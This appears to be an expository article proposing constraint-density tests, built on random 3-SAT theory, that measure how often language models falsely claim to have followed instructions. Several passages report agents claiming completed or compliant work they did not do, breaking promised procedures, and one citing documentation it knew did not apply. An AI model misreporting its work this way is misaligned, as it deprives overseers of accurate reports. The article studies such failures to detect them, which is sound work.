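# Using constraint density to measure when language models falsely report following instructions

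## What the test would measure

In computer science, the constraint density of a problem is the number of conditions it imposes divided by the number of choices it leaves open. When the conditions are drawn at random, this ratio is a good predictor of how much work a conventional solver will need. It could also set the difficulty of a test for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A tester would give a model a set of instructions at a chosen density, use a program to check the answer against each one, and compare the results with the model's own account of its work. The test would measure how many instructions the model can satisfy at once and how truthfully it reports its failures.

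Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives a prompt that would suit such a test. It asks for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Suppose a model meets every condition except the first, because it uses "the" once, and then says it has met all four. A few lines of code can find the "e" and show that the model's statement is false.

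Similar failures happen in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent (a model that runs commands and edits files on its own) that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, in another copy of the repository, so the changes had never reached it.

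Each condition in these examples is a constraint, and an instruction is a constraint stated in ordinary language. A checker is a program that decides, without help from a language model, whether an answer meets a constraint. A compliance report is the model's statement about whether its own answer does so, and the report is false when the checker's result contradicts it.

### A problem small enough to solve by hand

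Essays are hard to study theoretically because nobody can count the possible essays. Logic puzzles are easier to control. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) turns logical formulas into restaurant orders. Each dish is a variable with two possible values, ordered or left out. Each diner is a constraint, satisfied if the order includes at least one dish the diner likes or omits at least one the diner dislikes. The paper's sample prompt has six diners and five dishes: nachos (N), ratatouille (R), pie (P), burger (B) and ravioli (V). In the right-hand column, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

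| Diner | As an instruction | As a clause |
|---|---|---|
| Jay | Order nachos or ratatouille, or leave out pie | N ∨ R ∨ ¬P |
| Ada | Order pie, or leave out burger or ravioli | P ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬V |
| Zoe | Order ravioli, or leave out pie or burger | V ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬B |
| Arun | Order ratatouille, or leave out pie or nachos | R ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬N |
| Ula | Order ratatouille, or leave out ravioli or nachos | R ∨ ¬V ∨ ¬N |
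| Ying | Order nachos or ratatouille, or leave out burger | N ∨ R ∨ ¬B |

A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The whole formula joins the six clauses with "and", so every diner has to be happy. 3-SAT, short for 3-satisfiability, is the task of finding values that make the whole formula true, or deciding whether any exist, when each clause has three alternatives. A formula is satisfiable if at least one choice of values makes every clause true; otherwise it is unsatisfiable.

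This one is easy. Ordering ratatouille satisfies Jay, Arun, Ula and Ying, and leaving out the burger satisfies Ada and Zoe, so the other three dishes don't matter once those two choices are made. Of the 32 possible orders, 16 satisfy everybody. Ordering everything except pie satisfies everyone except Ada, who would have been happy with pie, no burger or no ravioli.

The constraint density α is six clauses divided by five variables, or 1.2. This is far below about 4.27, the density at which large random 3-SAT formulas switch from almost surely satisfiable to almost surely unsatisfiable.

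An unsatisfiable formula can be just as small. Suppose eight diners each like or dislike each of three dishes, and no two agree on all three. Each diner rules out a different one of the eight possible orders, so no order works. Removing any one diner leaves exactly one order that works. The two versions form a matched pair, with nearly identical text but opposite answers.

### Finding, checking and ruling out

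Checking a proposed order takes one pass down the list of diners, looking up at most three dishes for each. For 100 dishes and 427 diners (a formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses), that is at most 1,281 lookups. Finding an order that works may take far longer, because 100 dishes allow 2^100 orders, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Some methods are faster than trying every order. One simple randomised algorithm, known since 1999, takes roughly (4/3)^n steps for n variables. That is still about three trillion steps for 100 variables, and each additional variable increases the number by a third.

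These figures describe the worst case. Modern solvers can solve many practical formulas with tens of thousands of variables, because such formulas have structure to exploit. But no known method is fast on every 3-SAT formula. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every instance would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that complexity theorists had long considered this result a warm-up for P versus NP.

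The claim that *no* solution exists is even harder to check. One working order is enough to show that a formula is satisfiable, but showing that it is unsatisfiable means ruling out every order. A standard way to do this is a resolution proof, which repeatedly takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and merges what is left after removing that variable. For example, "x or y or z" and "x or y or not z" together imply "x or y". For the eight diners above, seven such merges lead to a contradiction, which completes the proof.

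In other families of formulas, the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, builds tests from such families, including one that encodes the task of putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no sharing. A person can see by counting that this is impossible, so the exponential growth doesn't apply to every kind of proof. Still, nobody knows a proof method that gives short, quickly checkable proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

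This asymmetry makes constraint problems useful for testing honesty. A model may have no realistic way to find a solution but still be able to recognize that its answer breaks the ninth clause, so failing to solve the problem doesn't excuse a false report. Written instructions can have the same property. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following many instructions across a conversation, includes a request for a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Checking the story only requires reading 26 initial letters, but twelve Claude and open-weight models failed to write one in all 369 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31 tasks.

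The story also shows a weakness in the argument. Nothing in complexity theory makes an alphabetical story hard, and a patient person could write one, so a task can be hard for a language model for reasons that the theory of solvers does not cover. Checking may be hard for such reasons too. A program can easily check every clause in a single pass, but a model has to work through them one by one without a slip, and it may not do so. *When Verification Fails* (2026), a study of how models verify scientific claims, raises the possibility that they accept their own wrong answers after checking only the most conspicuous constraints. Even when a problem is easy to check, we still have to measure whether a given model can check it.

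### Four kinds of false statement

A model can say several false things about a constraint problem, and different evidence refutes each.

| What the model says | What is true | Evidence that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Everyone is satisfied" | The order leaves Ada out | One pass through the constraints |
| "Here is an order that suits all eight" | No such order exists | The same pass, plus a solver's proof that no answer could have passed |
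| "No order can work" | Sixteen orders work | Any one of them |
| "I went through all 32 orders" | The model tried two | A record of what the model did |

The test would mainly measure the false-report rate, which is the share of answers breaking at least one instruction that the model reported as fully compliant. The rate covers only failed answers because the number of false reports can rise simply because the model fails more often. If a model fails 10 tasks in 100 at low density and 90 in 100 at high density, and misreports half of its failures in both cases, the number of false reports rises from 5 to 45 even though the model is no less candid about its failures.

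Impossible tasks guarantee a failure, so any claim of success is false. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) creates them by disabling every tool an agent could use to read a file and then asking for work based on that file. Vasileva's benchmark has 444 prompts that are logically impossible, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". With formulas, though, a claim of success may reflect little more than a general tendency to answer "satisfiable". Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found that most of the models they tested called nearly every formula satisfiable, whatever its density. They therefore match each satisfiable formula with an unsatisfiable one and give credit only when a model gets both right, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" gets no credit despite being right about half the formulas.

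Falsely calling a task impossible is easy to overlook because it resembles an honest admission of defeat. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), some models rarely returned the empty answer, meaning "no solution", on problems of size 10 but did so far more often at size 30, apparently because the problems looked hard. Appearance also mattered in Verma's results, where Llama 3.3 wrongly declared 19% of satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable when they resembled the pigeonhole problem, compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size and density. A test that counted every claim of impossibility as honest would reward the false ones too.

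Checking claims about procedure requires a different kind of record, since a finished answer rarely shows how the model arrived at it. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, told models to open files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions but broke its promise each time by taking a shortcut, which only the log of its tool calls revealed. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, examined what agents said afterwards. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. By that lenient standard, agents left some file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a full review. A constraint test could detect false claims like these only if it logged the model's actions as well as its answers.

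### Mistakes and lies

Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming so that it "requires no inference about intent", and the false-report rate works the same way. This keeps the scoring objective, but it combines two kinds of false report that call for different remedies. A model may report compliance because it never checked its answer or made a mistake when checking, or it may do so despite having every indication that the answer fails. A lie, in the ordinary sense, is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Whether language models have beliefs in the full sense is disputed, but a tester can at least find out whether a model recognises the failure when asked another way, for instance by having it grade the same answer in a fresh conversation.

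Workplace simulations show why the distinction needs its own test. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. Another language model classified a sample of 178 violations, and in 60 of them it judged that the agent had falsely claimed compliance in its final report. Ignorance of the rule explains few of the violations. In 87 of 98 sampled cases where the rule was in an internal document, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

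One run is especially hard to explain as an oversight. A payment needed two signatures and had one. The agent noted in its reasoning that the exception procedure was for re-sending payments a bank had returned, used the procedure anyway, and reported that it had acted "as per the documentation". Even so, the transcript doesn't rule out that the agent had convinced itself the exception applied.

A clause leaves less room for interpretation than an office manual does, because Ada either gets what she wants or doesn't, with no exception procedure. If a model can reliably identify the broken clause when asked to check, yet reports full compliance when asked to solve, it probably didn't misunderstand the rule, though it may have been careless.

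### The chain of assumptions

Using density as the dial for such a test depends on three assumptions, and they are not equally secure.

The test requires density to control how hard a problem is for a solver. This is well supported for random 3-SAT, where Hazra and colleagues show that the running time of MiniSAT, a standard solver, spikes near the threshold. It does not necessarily hold for other kinds of problems, since Verma constructs formulas with nearly the same density that take a solver vastly different amounts of effort.

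Solver difficulty then has to control how often models fail, but the evidence on this conflicts. Hazra and colleagues found that most models' accuracy dropped to about 10% in the region that is hard for solvers. Verma held density nearly constant and found that formulas harder for solvers were not consistently harder for three language models.

Finally, the test assumes that failures give models occasion to report falsely. In one sense they must, since a report of compliance can only be false if the answer broke an instruction. But failures need not make false reports more likely. As density rises, the false-report rate could rise, stay flat, or even fall if badly failed answers are easier to recognise than near misses. This assumption can also hold without the other two. Any reliable way of making models fail, such as adding instructions one at a time, would supply the failed answers, but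 it would lack the theory that makes density an attractive variable to adjust.

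## Why random constraint problems are hardest near a critical density

Much of what researchers know about density and difficulty comes from random 3-SAT, partly because a computer can generate as many of these formulas as they need. In *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, Crawford and Auton (1996) made each clause by picking three different variables at random and negating each with probability one half. In the restaurant version, each new diner picks three different dishes at random and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to like or dislike it. The experimenter chooses only the number of variables, n, and the number of clauses, m.

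Those two numbers determine the expected number of solutions. A clause rules out exactly one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so any particular order satisfies a random diner with probability 7/8. The diners' tastes are independent, so the order satisfies all m diners with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n possible orders, which makes the expected number of solutions

2^n × (7/8)^m.

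For five dishes and six diners this comes to about 14.4, and the formula in the restaurant example has 16.

Replacing m with αn gives (2 × (7/8)^α)^n, which grows exponentially with n if 2 × (7/8)^α is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. It equals 1 at α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The probability that a random formula has any solution can't exceed the expected number of solutions, so large random formulas denser than 5.19 are almost surely unsatisfiable. This is called the first-moment bound because it uses only the average number of solutions.

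### Why the threshold is lower than 5.19

Below a density of 5.19, the average number of solutions is a poor guide to the typical formula. Crawford and Auton generated 10,000 formulas with 100 variables and 429 clauses, a density of 4.29, and found that 49.7% were satisfiable. The expected number of solutions at that size is about 168,000. Since about half the formulas have none, the others must have about 337,000 each on average.

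Solutions come in bunches because most of them have variables that can switch value without breaking any clause. A variable can switch unless some clause relies on it alone. Seven patterns of true and false alternatives satisfy a clause, and three of them have only one true alternative. Averaged over all pairs of a formula and one of its solutions, each variable is therefore the only support for 3α/7 clauses, or 1.83 clauses at a density of 4.267. In large formulas this number follows a Poisson distribution across variables, so about 16% of variables (e^−1.83) are not the only support for any clause and can take either value. A solution with 100 variables has around 16 neighbours that differ from it in one variable, and many more that combine several changes. A few formulas with huge numbers of solutions keep the average number of solutions high after most formulas have lost all of theirs.

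The figure of 4.267 for the true threshold comes from the cavity method, which physicists developed to study disordered magnets. The method calculates how a system with one element removed would constrain that element. Mézard and Zecchina applied it to random 3-SAT in *The random K-satisfiability problem* (2002), a companion to a paper they wrote with Parisi for *Science*. This work led to a procedure called survey propagation. A clause forces the value of a variable when all the clause's other alternatives are false. For each variable, survey propagation estimates the probability that the surrounding clauses force a particular value, and it repeats the estimates until they settle. The settled values are then used to estimate how many separate groups of solutions exist. The predicted threshold is the density at which the logarithm of the number of groups, divided by the number of variables,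 falls to zero.

None of this proved that 3-SAT has a fixed threshold, and for decades nobody could. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, recounts the history for k-SAT, the general problem in which each clause has k alternatives. Chvátal and Reed conjectured in 1992 that a fixed threshold exists for every k, and proved it for k = 2. Friedgut later showed that the switch becomes sharp as formulas grow, but his theorem did not rule out its location changing with n. About a decade ago, Ding, Sly and Sun proved the conjecture for all sufficiently large k and confirmed the physicists' values for those k. One part of their proof as written requires k to be at least 3,269, according to Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*. In 2026 Carenini, and shortly afterwards OpenAI, proved the conjecture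 for every k from 3 upwards.

The OpenAI proof, as Gamarnik explains it, also shows how added clauses make a formula unsatisfiable. If random clauses are added one at a time, the formula's breaking point is the last point at which it is still satisfiable. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution. A new clause can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all three of its variables are frozen at values that make the clause false. If f of the n variables are frozen, the probability of this is (f/(2n))^3, which is 1 in 8,000 when a tenth of the variables are frozen and 1 in 8 when all of them are. The proof shows that, averaged over a wide range of densities, few variables are frozen. The breaking point of a 3-SAT formula therefore varies by at most order n^(5/6), which becomes negligible beside n as n grows. A separate argument shows that the typical breaking point,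 divided by n, converges to one value.

Achlioptas and Vorobyev proved that the 3-SAT threshold is at most 4.26678429403, which matches the physicists' prediction to that many digits. Vorobyev had come close a month earlier in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026), which also cites a proof that the threshold is at least 3.52. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (2026) describes the threshold exactly, as the largest density at which a certain expression from physics equals zero, but that description doesn't by itself give a numerical value. So 4.267 is proved as an upper bound, but the evidence that the threshold is no lower still comes from physics and experiment. This is precise enough for building a test, because practical tests use formulas so small that the effects of their size are much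 more uncertain than the threshold.

### How the solver's work rises and falls

*Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) linked the threshold for satisfiability, which does not directly measure effort, to how hard problems are to solve. Cheeseman and his colleagues wanted to understand why programs easily solved most random examples of NP-complete problems, which are supposed to be hard. They ran backtracking searches on several problems, including colouring a network so that no two linked nodes match and finding a circuit that visits every node once. In both cases, search effort rose steeply at the number of links per node where the probability of a solution changed abruptly. Their data were thin, with 20 random networks per point for circuits and about five for colouring, where measuring the probability of a solution inside the transition would have taken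 too much computation.

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) ran large-scale experiments on satisfiability in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*. Random formulas had a reputation for being easy, but the experiments showed that they were hard with the right distribution and number of clauses. The hardest formulas lay near the point where half were satisfiable.

Following a backtracking solver helps explain why. The solver picks a variable and tries a value. It deletes the clauses that this value satisfies and crosses out any alternative it makes false in the remaining clauses. If a clause has only one alternative left, the solver has to make it true, which may leave other clauses with only one alternative. If a clause has none left, the solver returns to an earlier choice and tries the other value. In the restaurant example, suppose the solver leaves out ratatouille and orders nachos.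 Arun's clause then forces it to leave out pie, and Ula's forces it to leave out ravioli. After these two choices, every clause is satisfied with or without the burger.

At a density of 2, each variable appears in six clauses on average, and a formula with 100 variables has an expected 2^61 solutions. A choice rarely rules out all of them, so the solver can usually continue until it finds one.

Near the threshold, each variable appears in about 13 clauses and solutions are scarce, but many assignments satisfy nearly every clause. An early choice can rule out every solution, yet the remaining clauses are loose enough to allow dozens more choices before a conflict appears. The solver then has to try every combination of those later choices before it can undo the early one. Cheeseman and colleagues saw this in a colouring program, which often backtracked, sometimes all the way to the start,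 because near-solutions looked like solutions until they were almost complete.

At a density of 10, each variable appears in 30 clauses. Setting it to either value satisfies about 15 of them and shortens the other 15, so forced values quickly accumulate and conflict. A solution almost never exists, but the solver reaches a contradiction early on each path and has few paths to explore.

Crawford and Auton measured the effect by counting branch points, the places where their solver had to try both values of a variable. For formulas with 200 variables, the solver averaged 1,268 branch points with 854 clauses and only 8 with 2,000 clauses. They also generated a million formulas at each of several densities between 1.8 and 3.0. Even the hardest of these needed far fewer branch points than the 305 needed for the easiest unsatisfiable formula near the threshold.

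This pattern is usually called easy-hard-easy, but the second "easy" overstates how much the difficulty falls above the threshold. Near the threshold, the number of branch points doubled with every 19.5 additional variables, and at a density of 10 it still doubled with every 68. Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues (2003), in *Random 3-SAT*, prefer "easy–hard–less hard". They cite a proof that resolution, the method of merging clauses until a contradiction appears, needs exponentially long proofs for random formulas above a density of about 5.2. This limits every ordinary backtracking solver, since its failed search amounts to a resolution proof.

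*Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) explains the hardness peak as an average over satisfiable formulas, which get harder as density rises and solutions become scarcer, and unsatisfiable formulas, which get easier as contradictions become shallower. Most formulas are satisfiable below the threshold and unsatisfiable above it, so a change in overall accuracy from one density to another may come partly from the changing mix. Reporting accuracy separately for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas avoids this problem.

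### How solutions split into clusters

Density affects how solutions are arranged as well as how many there are. At low densities, you can get from almost any solution to almost any other by changing a few variables at a time while keeping every clause satisfied. As density rises, but still well below the satisfiability threshold, the solutions split into exponentially many separate clusters. Small changes still connect the solutions within a cluster, but moving to another cluster requires changing a large share of the variables at once. At higher densities still, a small number of clusters holds nearly all the remaining solutions, a stage physicists call condensation. Krzakala and colleagues mapped these stages for random satisfiability and colouring in 2007.

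Clustering gives a geometric picture of why a search can get stuck at a near-solution. A program that repairs an assignment one variable at a time may reach a point where any single change violates more constraints, even though a solution exists that differs in many variables. Cheeseman and colleagues had already described such near-solutions, separated by what physicists call "high energy barriers", and noted that a repair-based colouring program had difficulty in the same region as the backtracking programs.

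Answers near the threshold could also be harder to judge by a partial check. An assignment deep in one of these traps may break only one or two of several hundred clauses, and a reader who samples a few clauses would probably miss them. If two of 427 clauses are broken, a random sample of 20 has about a 91% chance of containing neither. A program that checks every clause would still find both, with no more work per clause than at other densities.

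### Small formulas have blurred thresholds

The threshold is a statement about formulas that grow without limit. Crawford and Auton's measurements show how far small ones depart from it.

| Variables | Clauses | Clauses per variable | Satisfiable | Average branch points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92 | 4.60 | 50.4% | 1 |
| 60 | 260 | 4.33 | 49.1% | 9 |
| 100 | 429 | 4.29 | 49.7% | 36 |
| 200 | 853 | 4.27 | 50.1% | 1,264 |
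| 240 | 1,024 | 4.27 | 49.7% | 5,323 |

With 20 variables, the halfway point is at 4.60 clauses per variable instead of 4.27. In the extreme case of three variables, a formula is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight possible clauses. Drawing all eight at random typically takes about 19 draws, or more than six per variable.

The switch is also more gradual in small formulas. Near the density where half the formulas are satisfiable, raising the density by 0.1 lowers the satisfiable share by about 5 percentage points with 20 variables and by about 31 points with 200. At a density of 4.4, which is past the threshold for large formulas, 60% of the 20-variable formulas were still satisfiable.

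Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction*, found a regularity in this blurring. They used finite-size scaling, a technique that physicists apply to systems too small to show a perfectly sharp transition. If α_c is the threshold, they plotted the unsatisfiable share against

n^(2/3) × (α − α_c) / α_c

instead of against density itself. The curves for formulas of different sizes then fell on top of one another. It follows that the width of the transition shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), so a formula with eight times as many variables has a transition a quarter as wide. Kirkpatrick and Selman brought the method to a wider audience in *Science* in 1994, with *Critical Behavior in the Satisfiability of Random Boolean Expressions*.

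Scaling describes small formulas well but is less reliable for estimating the threshold in the limit of large ones. Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues got their best fit with a threshold of 4.17, and *What makes a phase transition?* (2010) reports Kirkpatrick and Selman's estimate as 4.15 ± 0.05, both well below the theoretical value of 4.267. The 2010 paper repeated the analysis and found that its own curves lined up much better around 4.12 than around 4.267. A tester should therefore measure the halfway point for the formula size in use, which takes a solver a few minutes, instead of using the theoretical value.

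At 20 variables, the solver needed one branch point on average at the supposed peak (last column of the table). Changing the density of such small formulas affects whether a solution exists, but it barely changes how hard a solver has to work, because they are easy at every density. A test of language models would need formulas with a hundred variables or more to produce a pronounced hardness peak, so its prompts would have to contain hundreds of clauses.

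### Comparing different kinds of constraint

Clauses per variable is a sensible measure of constraint density when all the constraints are alike, but not when they differ in strength. A ban on one word and a requirement that every sentence rhyme each count as one constraint, although the rhyme requirement rules out far more essays.

Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (1996), in *The Constrainedness of Search*, proposed a measure that takes strength into account. Let N be the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidate answers, which is the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify one. The constrainedness of a random problem is

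κ = 1 − log2(expected number of solutions) / N.

With no constraints, every candidate is a solution and κ is 0. When the expected number of solutions is 1, κ is 1. Between these values, κ is the share of the N choices that the constraints use up, on average. For 3-SAT, N equals n and κ is 0.193α, so κ = 1 corresponds to the first-moment bound of α = 5.19.

A scheduling example shows how this works. Suppose someone has to place 20 meetings in 10 time slots. There are 10^20 possible timetables, so N is about 66.4. The 20 meetings form 190 pairs, and half of the pairs, 95, have a rule about which combinations of slots they may take. Each such pair has 100 combinations of slots, and the constraint tightness p is the share of these that its rule forbids. If the forbidden combinations are random, a timetable survives each rule with probability 1 − p, and the expected number of solutions is

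10^20 × (1 − p)^95.

Putting this into the definition gives κ = 4.75 × log10(1/(1 − p)). This equals 1 when 1 − p is 10^(−1/4.75), or about 0.616, so the critical tightness is about 0.38. Each rule then forbids about 38 of the 100 combinations. The expected number of timetables falls steeply around this point, from about 190,000 when each rule forbids 30 combinations to 1.9 when it forbids 38 and about 1/46,000 when it forbids 45.

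Many different problems share the same κ. The tester could reach κ = 1 with rules for only 38 pairs of meetings if each rule forbade 70% of the combinations, or with rules for all 190 pairs if each forbade about 22%. The same number of rules can also give very different values of κ. If each of the 95 rules only forbids two meetings from sharing a slot, it excludes 10 combinations out of 100, and κ is 0.22, although the constraint density is still 4.75 rules per meeting. Gent and colleagues ran searches on problems of this size, with 20 variables and 10 values, and the search effort peaked around the transition whether a fifth, half or all of the pairs had a constraint.

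If κ were a perfect predictor, every kind of problem would switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at κ = 1. The real values are lower because solutions come in bunches, which is also why the 3-SAT threshold is below 5.19.

| Random problem | Location of the switch | κ at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2-SAT | 1 clause per variable | 0.42 |
| Finding a short enough tour of a set of cities | Depends on distances | 0.75 |
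| 3-SAT | 4.27 clauses per variable | 0.82 |
| Colouring a network with three colours | 4.6 links per node | 0.84 |
| 4-SAT | 9.93 clauses per variable | 0.92 |
| Splitting numbers into two groups with equal sums | Depends on size of numbers | 0.96 |

The figures for tours, colouring and splitting numbers are from Gent and colleagues, and those for satisfiability follow from the thresholds. As clauses get longer and weaker, κ at the threshold approaches 1. With ten alternatives per clause, the simple first-moment bound of 709.4 is very close to the physicists' predicted threshold of 708.9. Random planning tasks also have thresholds, but their candidate answers are harder to count.

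Gent and colleagues stress that κ describes a method of generating problems and has no meaning for a single problem. A prompt with four hand-picked instructions has no κ until someone specifies what other instructions might have appeared. Crawford and Auton similarly point out that a formula encoding a real timetable may contain 4.27 clauses per variable, but that this density tells us little about whether the formula is near any threshold. To use either measure, a tester has to draw the constraints at random from a known pool.

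### Thresholds in easy problems

Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that all NP-complete problems have a critical point near which the hard cases lie, and that problems with fast algorithms have none, or have one only at a small fixed size. They reported that 2-SAT, in which each clause has two alternatives, showed no such boundary, "as expected" for a problem with a fast algorithm.

Within a year, Chvátal and Reed had proved that 2-SAT has a threshold at exactly one clause per variable. 2-SAT is nevertheless easy at every density, including the threshold. The clause "nachos or pie" means that leaving out nachos requires pie and leaving out pie requires nachos. Every clause gives two such implications, and a program can follow them in chains. The formula is unsatisfiable only if, for some dish, a chain leads from ordering it to leaving it out and another leads back. Checking for such loops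 takes time proportional to the length of the formula. With three alternatives per clause, leaving out one dish still leaves a choice between two others, so the chains branch.

According to *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems*, the transition is continuous in 2-SAT, like a magnet gradually losing its strength when heated, and abrupt in 3-SAT, like ice melting. For a time, this difference seemed a possible explanation for why 3-SAT is hard.

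XOR-SAT shows that an abrupt threshold and clustered solutions are not enough to make a problem hard. Each constraint requires an odd or an even number of its variables to be true. For instance, a diner might insist on an odd number of dishes from among nachos, pie and burger. A constraint on three variables rules out half of the eight combinations, so the first-moment bound is one constraint per variable, and the actual threshold is about 0.918. As in 3-SAT, the change from solvable to unsolvable is abrupt, and the solutions split into clusters before it. But each constraint is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so adding two equations cancels the variables they share. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, solves the system in a number of steps that grows as the cube of its size.

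The same XOR-SAT problems can be very hard for a solver that works only with clauses. Translating one equation on three variables into ordinary 3-SAT takes four clauses, and a backtracking solver that doesn't detect the underlying equations can need exponential time. The difficulty near a threshold therefore depends on the methods available to the solver. Nobody knows in advance what method a language model uses, or whether it uses the same one at every density.

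A random constraint problem can have a known exact threshold without being hard near it. *The Satisfiability Threshold for a Seemingly Intractable Random Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (2012) noted that most random problems with known exact thresholds had polynomial-time algorithms, and it presented the first NP-complete example that also appeared to be hard near its threshold.

### Hard problems away from the threshold

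Averages and medians can miss rare formulas that are very hard to solve. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, generated 100,000 random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables at each of many densities and recorded the worst case. The worst formula took a simple backtracking solver 98,996 branches at a density of 2.0, where every generated formula was satisfiable, but only 1,238 at a density of 4.5, where the median was highest.

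Gent and Walsh traced the cause in a different family of random formulas, where clause lengths vary and such cases are more common. One satisfiable formula with 100 variables took more than 350 million branches and about a week of computing. The solver's first choice led to a subproblem with no solution, where it spent all but one of those branches. Two branches were enough to prove that the subproblem had no solution, but the solver didn't find that proof. When Gent and Walsh shuffled the clauses and renamed the variables, which doesn't change the logic, the solver found a solution on the first branch for more than half of the shuffled versions.

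Better solvers avoid many of these accidents. Crawford and Auton used a solver that chose its variables more carefully, and they found no hard low-density formulas among millions with 200 variables, though they allowed that some might appear at larger sizes. Gent and Walsh's result is still a reason for caution with any test that presents each formula in one fixed order, because an unlucky order can make an easy problem look hard. In *The SAT Phase Transition*, Gent and Walsh also found that difficulty varies much more when clauses have mixed lengths, as written instructions usually do, than when all clauses have the same length.

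Coarfa and colleagues tested whether the location of the hard region depends on the solver by comparing three that work on different principles. At each density, they increased the number of variables to see whether the median running time grew polynomially or exponentially. Growth became exponential at a density of about 3.8 for GRASP, a backtracking solver that learns from conflicts, and near 3 for CPLEX, a commercial optimiser that treats the variables as numbers. Both still had their steepest growth around the satisfiability threshold. For CUDD, growth became exponential somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and running time showed no peak at the threshold. CUDD builds a compact diagram of *all* the solutions instead of looking for one, so it can't stop early when there are plenty of them.

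The satisfiability threshold depends only on the random formulas, while the hardness peak also depends on the solver. Backtracking solvers reliably have a peak near the threshold, but a program with a different strategy may not, and language models could resemble either. Even for a single solver, difficulty depends on more than density, as Verma's formulas show.

Selecting formulas can also undo the usual effect of density. In ordinary random formulas, lower density means more solutions and less work for the solver. *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances* removed the advantage of having many solutions by keeping only formulas with exactly one. The peak in difficulty disappeared, and for several solvers, running time rose steadily as density fell. Difficulty also grew much faster with size for these sparse formulas than it does for ordinary formulas near the threshold, probably because each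 clause in a sparse formula gives little information about the one assignment that works. A tester might well prefer single-solution formulas because they are easy to grade, but lowering the density would then make the problems harder for the solver.

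## How language models perform on satisfiability problems as density rises

Solvers need the most computation near the satisfiability threshold, and Hazra and colleagues tested whether language models also do worst there. They generated formulas with 3 to 10 variables at densities from 1 to 11 and selected a pool of about 5,000 for their experiments. In the main version, they presented the formulas as menus like Jay and Ada's. A model had to return a list of dishes to order and a list of dishes to leave out, or two empty lists if no order could please everyone.

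GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high densities. In between, where some formulas are satisfiable and others aren't, their accuracy fell to about 10%. Putting three solved examples in the prompt didn't help in this range. DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, was more accurate in the hard range than the other models were in the easy ones.

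When half the formulas are unsatisfiable, a program that always returned two empty lists would score 50%, far above an accuracy of 10%. A model that scores 10% must get at least four in five of the unsatisfiable menus wrong, most likely by proposing an order that doesn't satisfy everyone.

The answers also contained compliance reports. In the paper's sample answer, the model goes through the six diners one at a time, names the dish that satisfies each, and correctly concludes that everyone is satisfied. Hazra and colleagues graded only the lists, so their results show how often models failed but not how often they claimed success in those cases.

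### Why small menus get harder

Ten dishes allow only 1,024 possible orders, so a solver needs little search. But the chance that a random order satisfies everyone falls sharply as density rises, from about 26% at a density of 1 to 7% at 2 and 0.3% at 4.3. Hazra and colleagues counted the solutions of each satisfiable formula and found that models other than R1 did better when a larger share of the possible orders worked, in both the easy and the hard ranges. Part of the drop in performance near the threshold may therefore reflect a lower chance of guessing a right answer, even if the models do nothing like a solver's search.

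The recovery at high density may not require much reasoning either. Almost every very dense formula is unsatisfiable, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate long inputs with that answer. One model, given a formula with ten variables, wrote that solving it by hand was "unfeasible" and then returned the empty answer, which the prompt reserved for unsatisfiable formulas. A test of honest reporting should therefore give models a separate answer for problems they can't solve.

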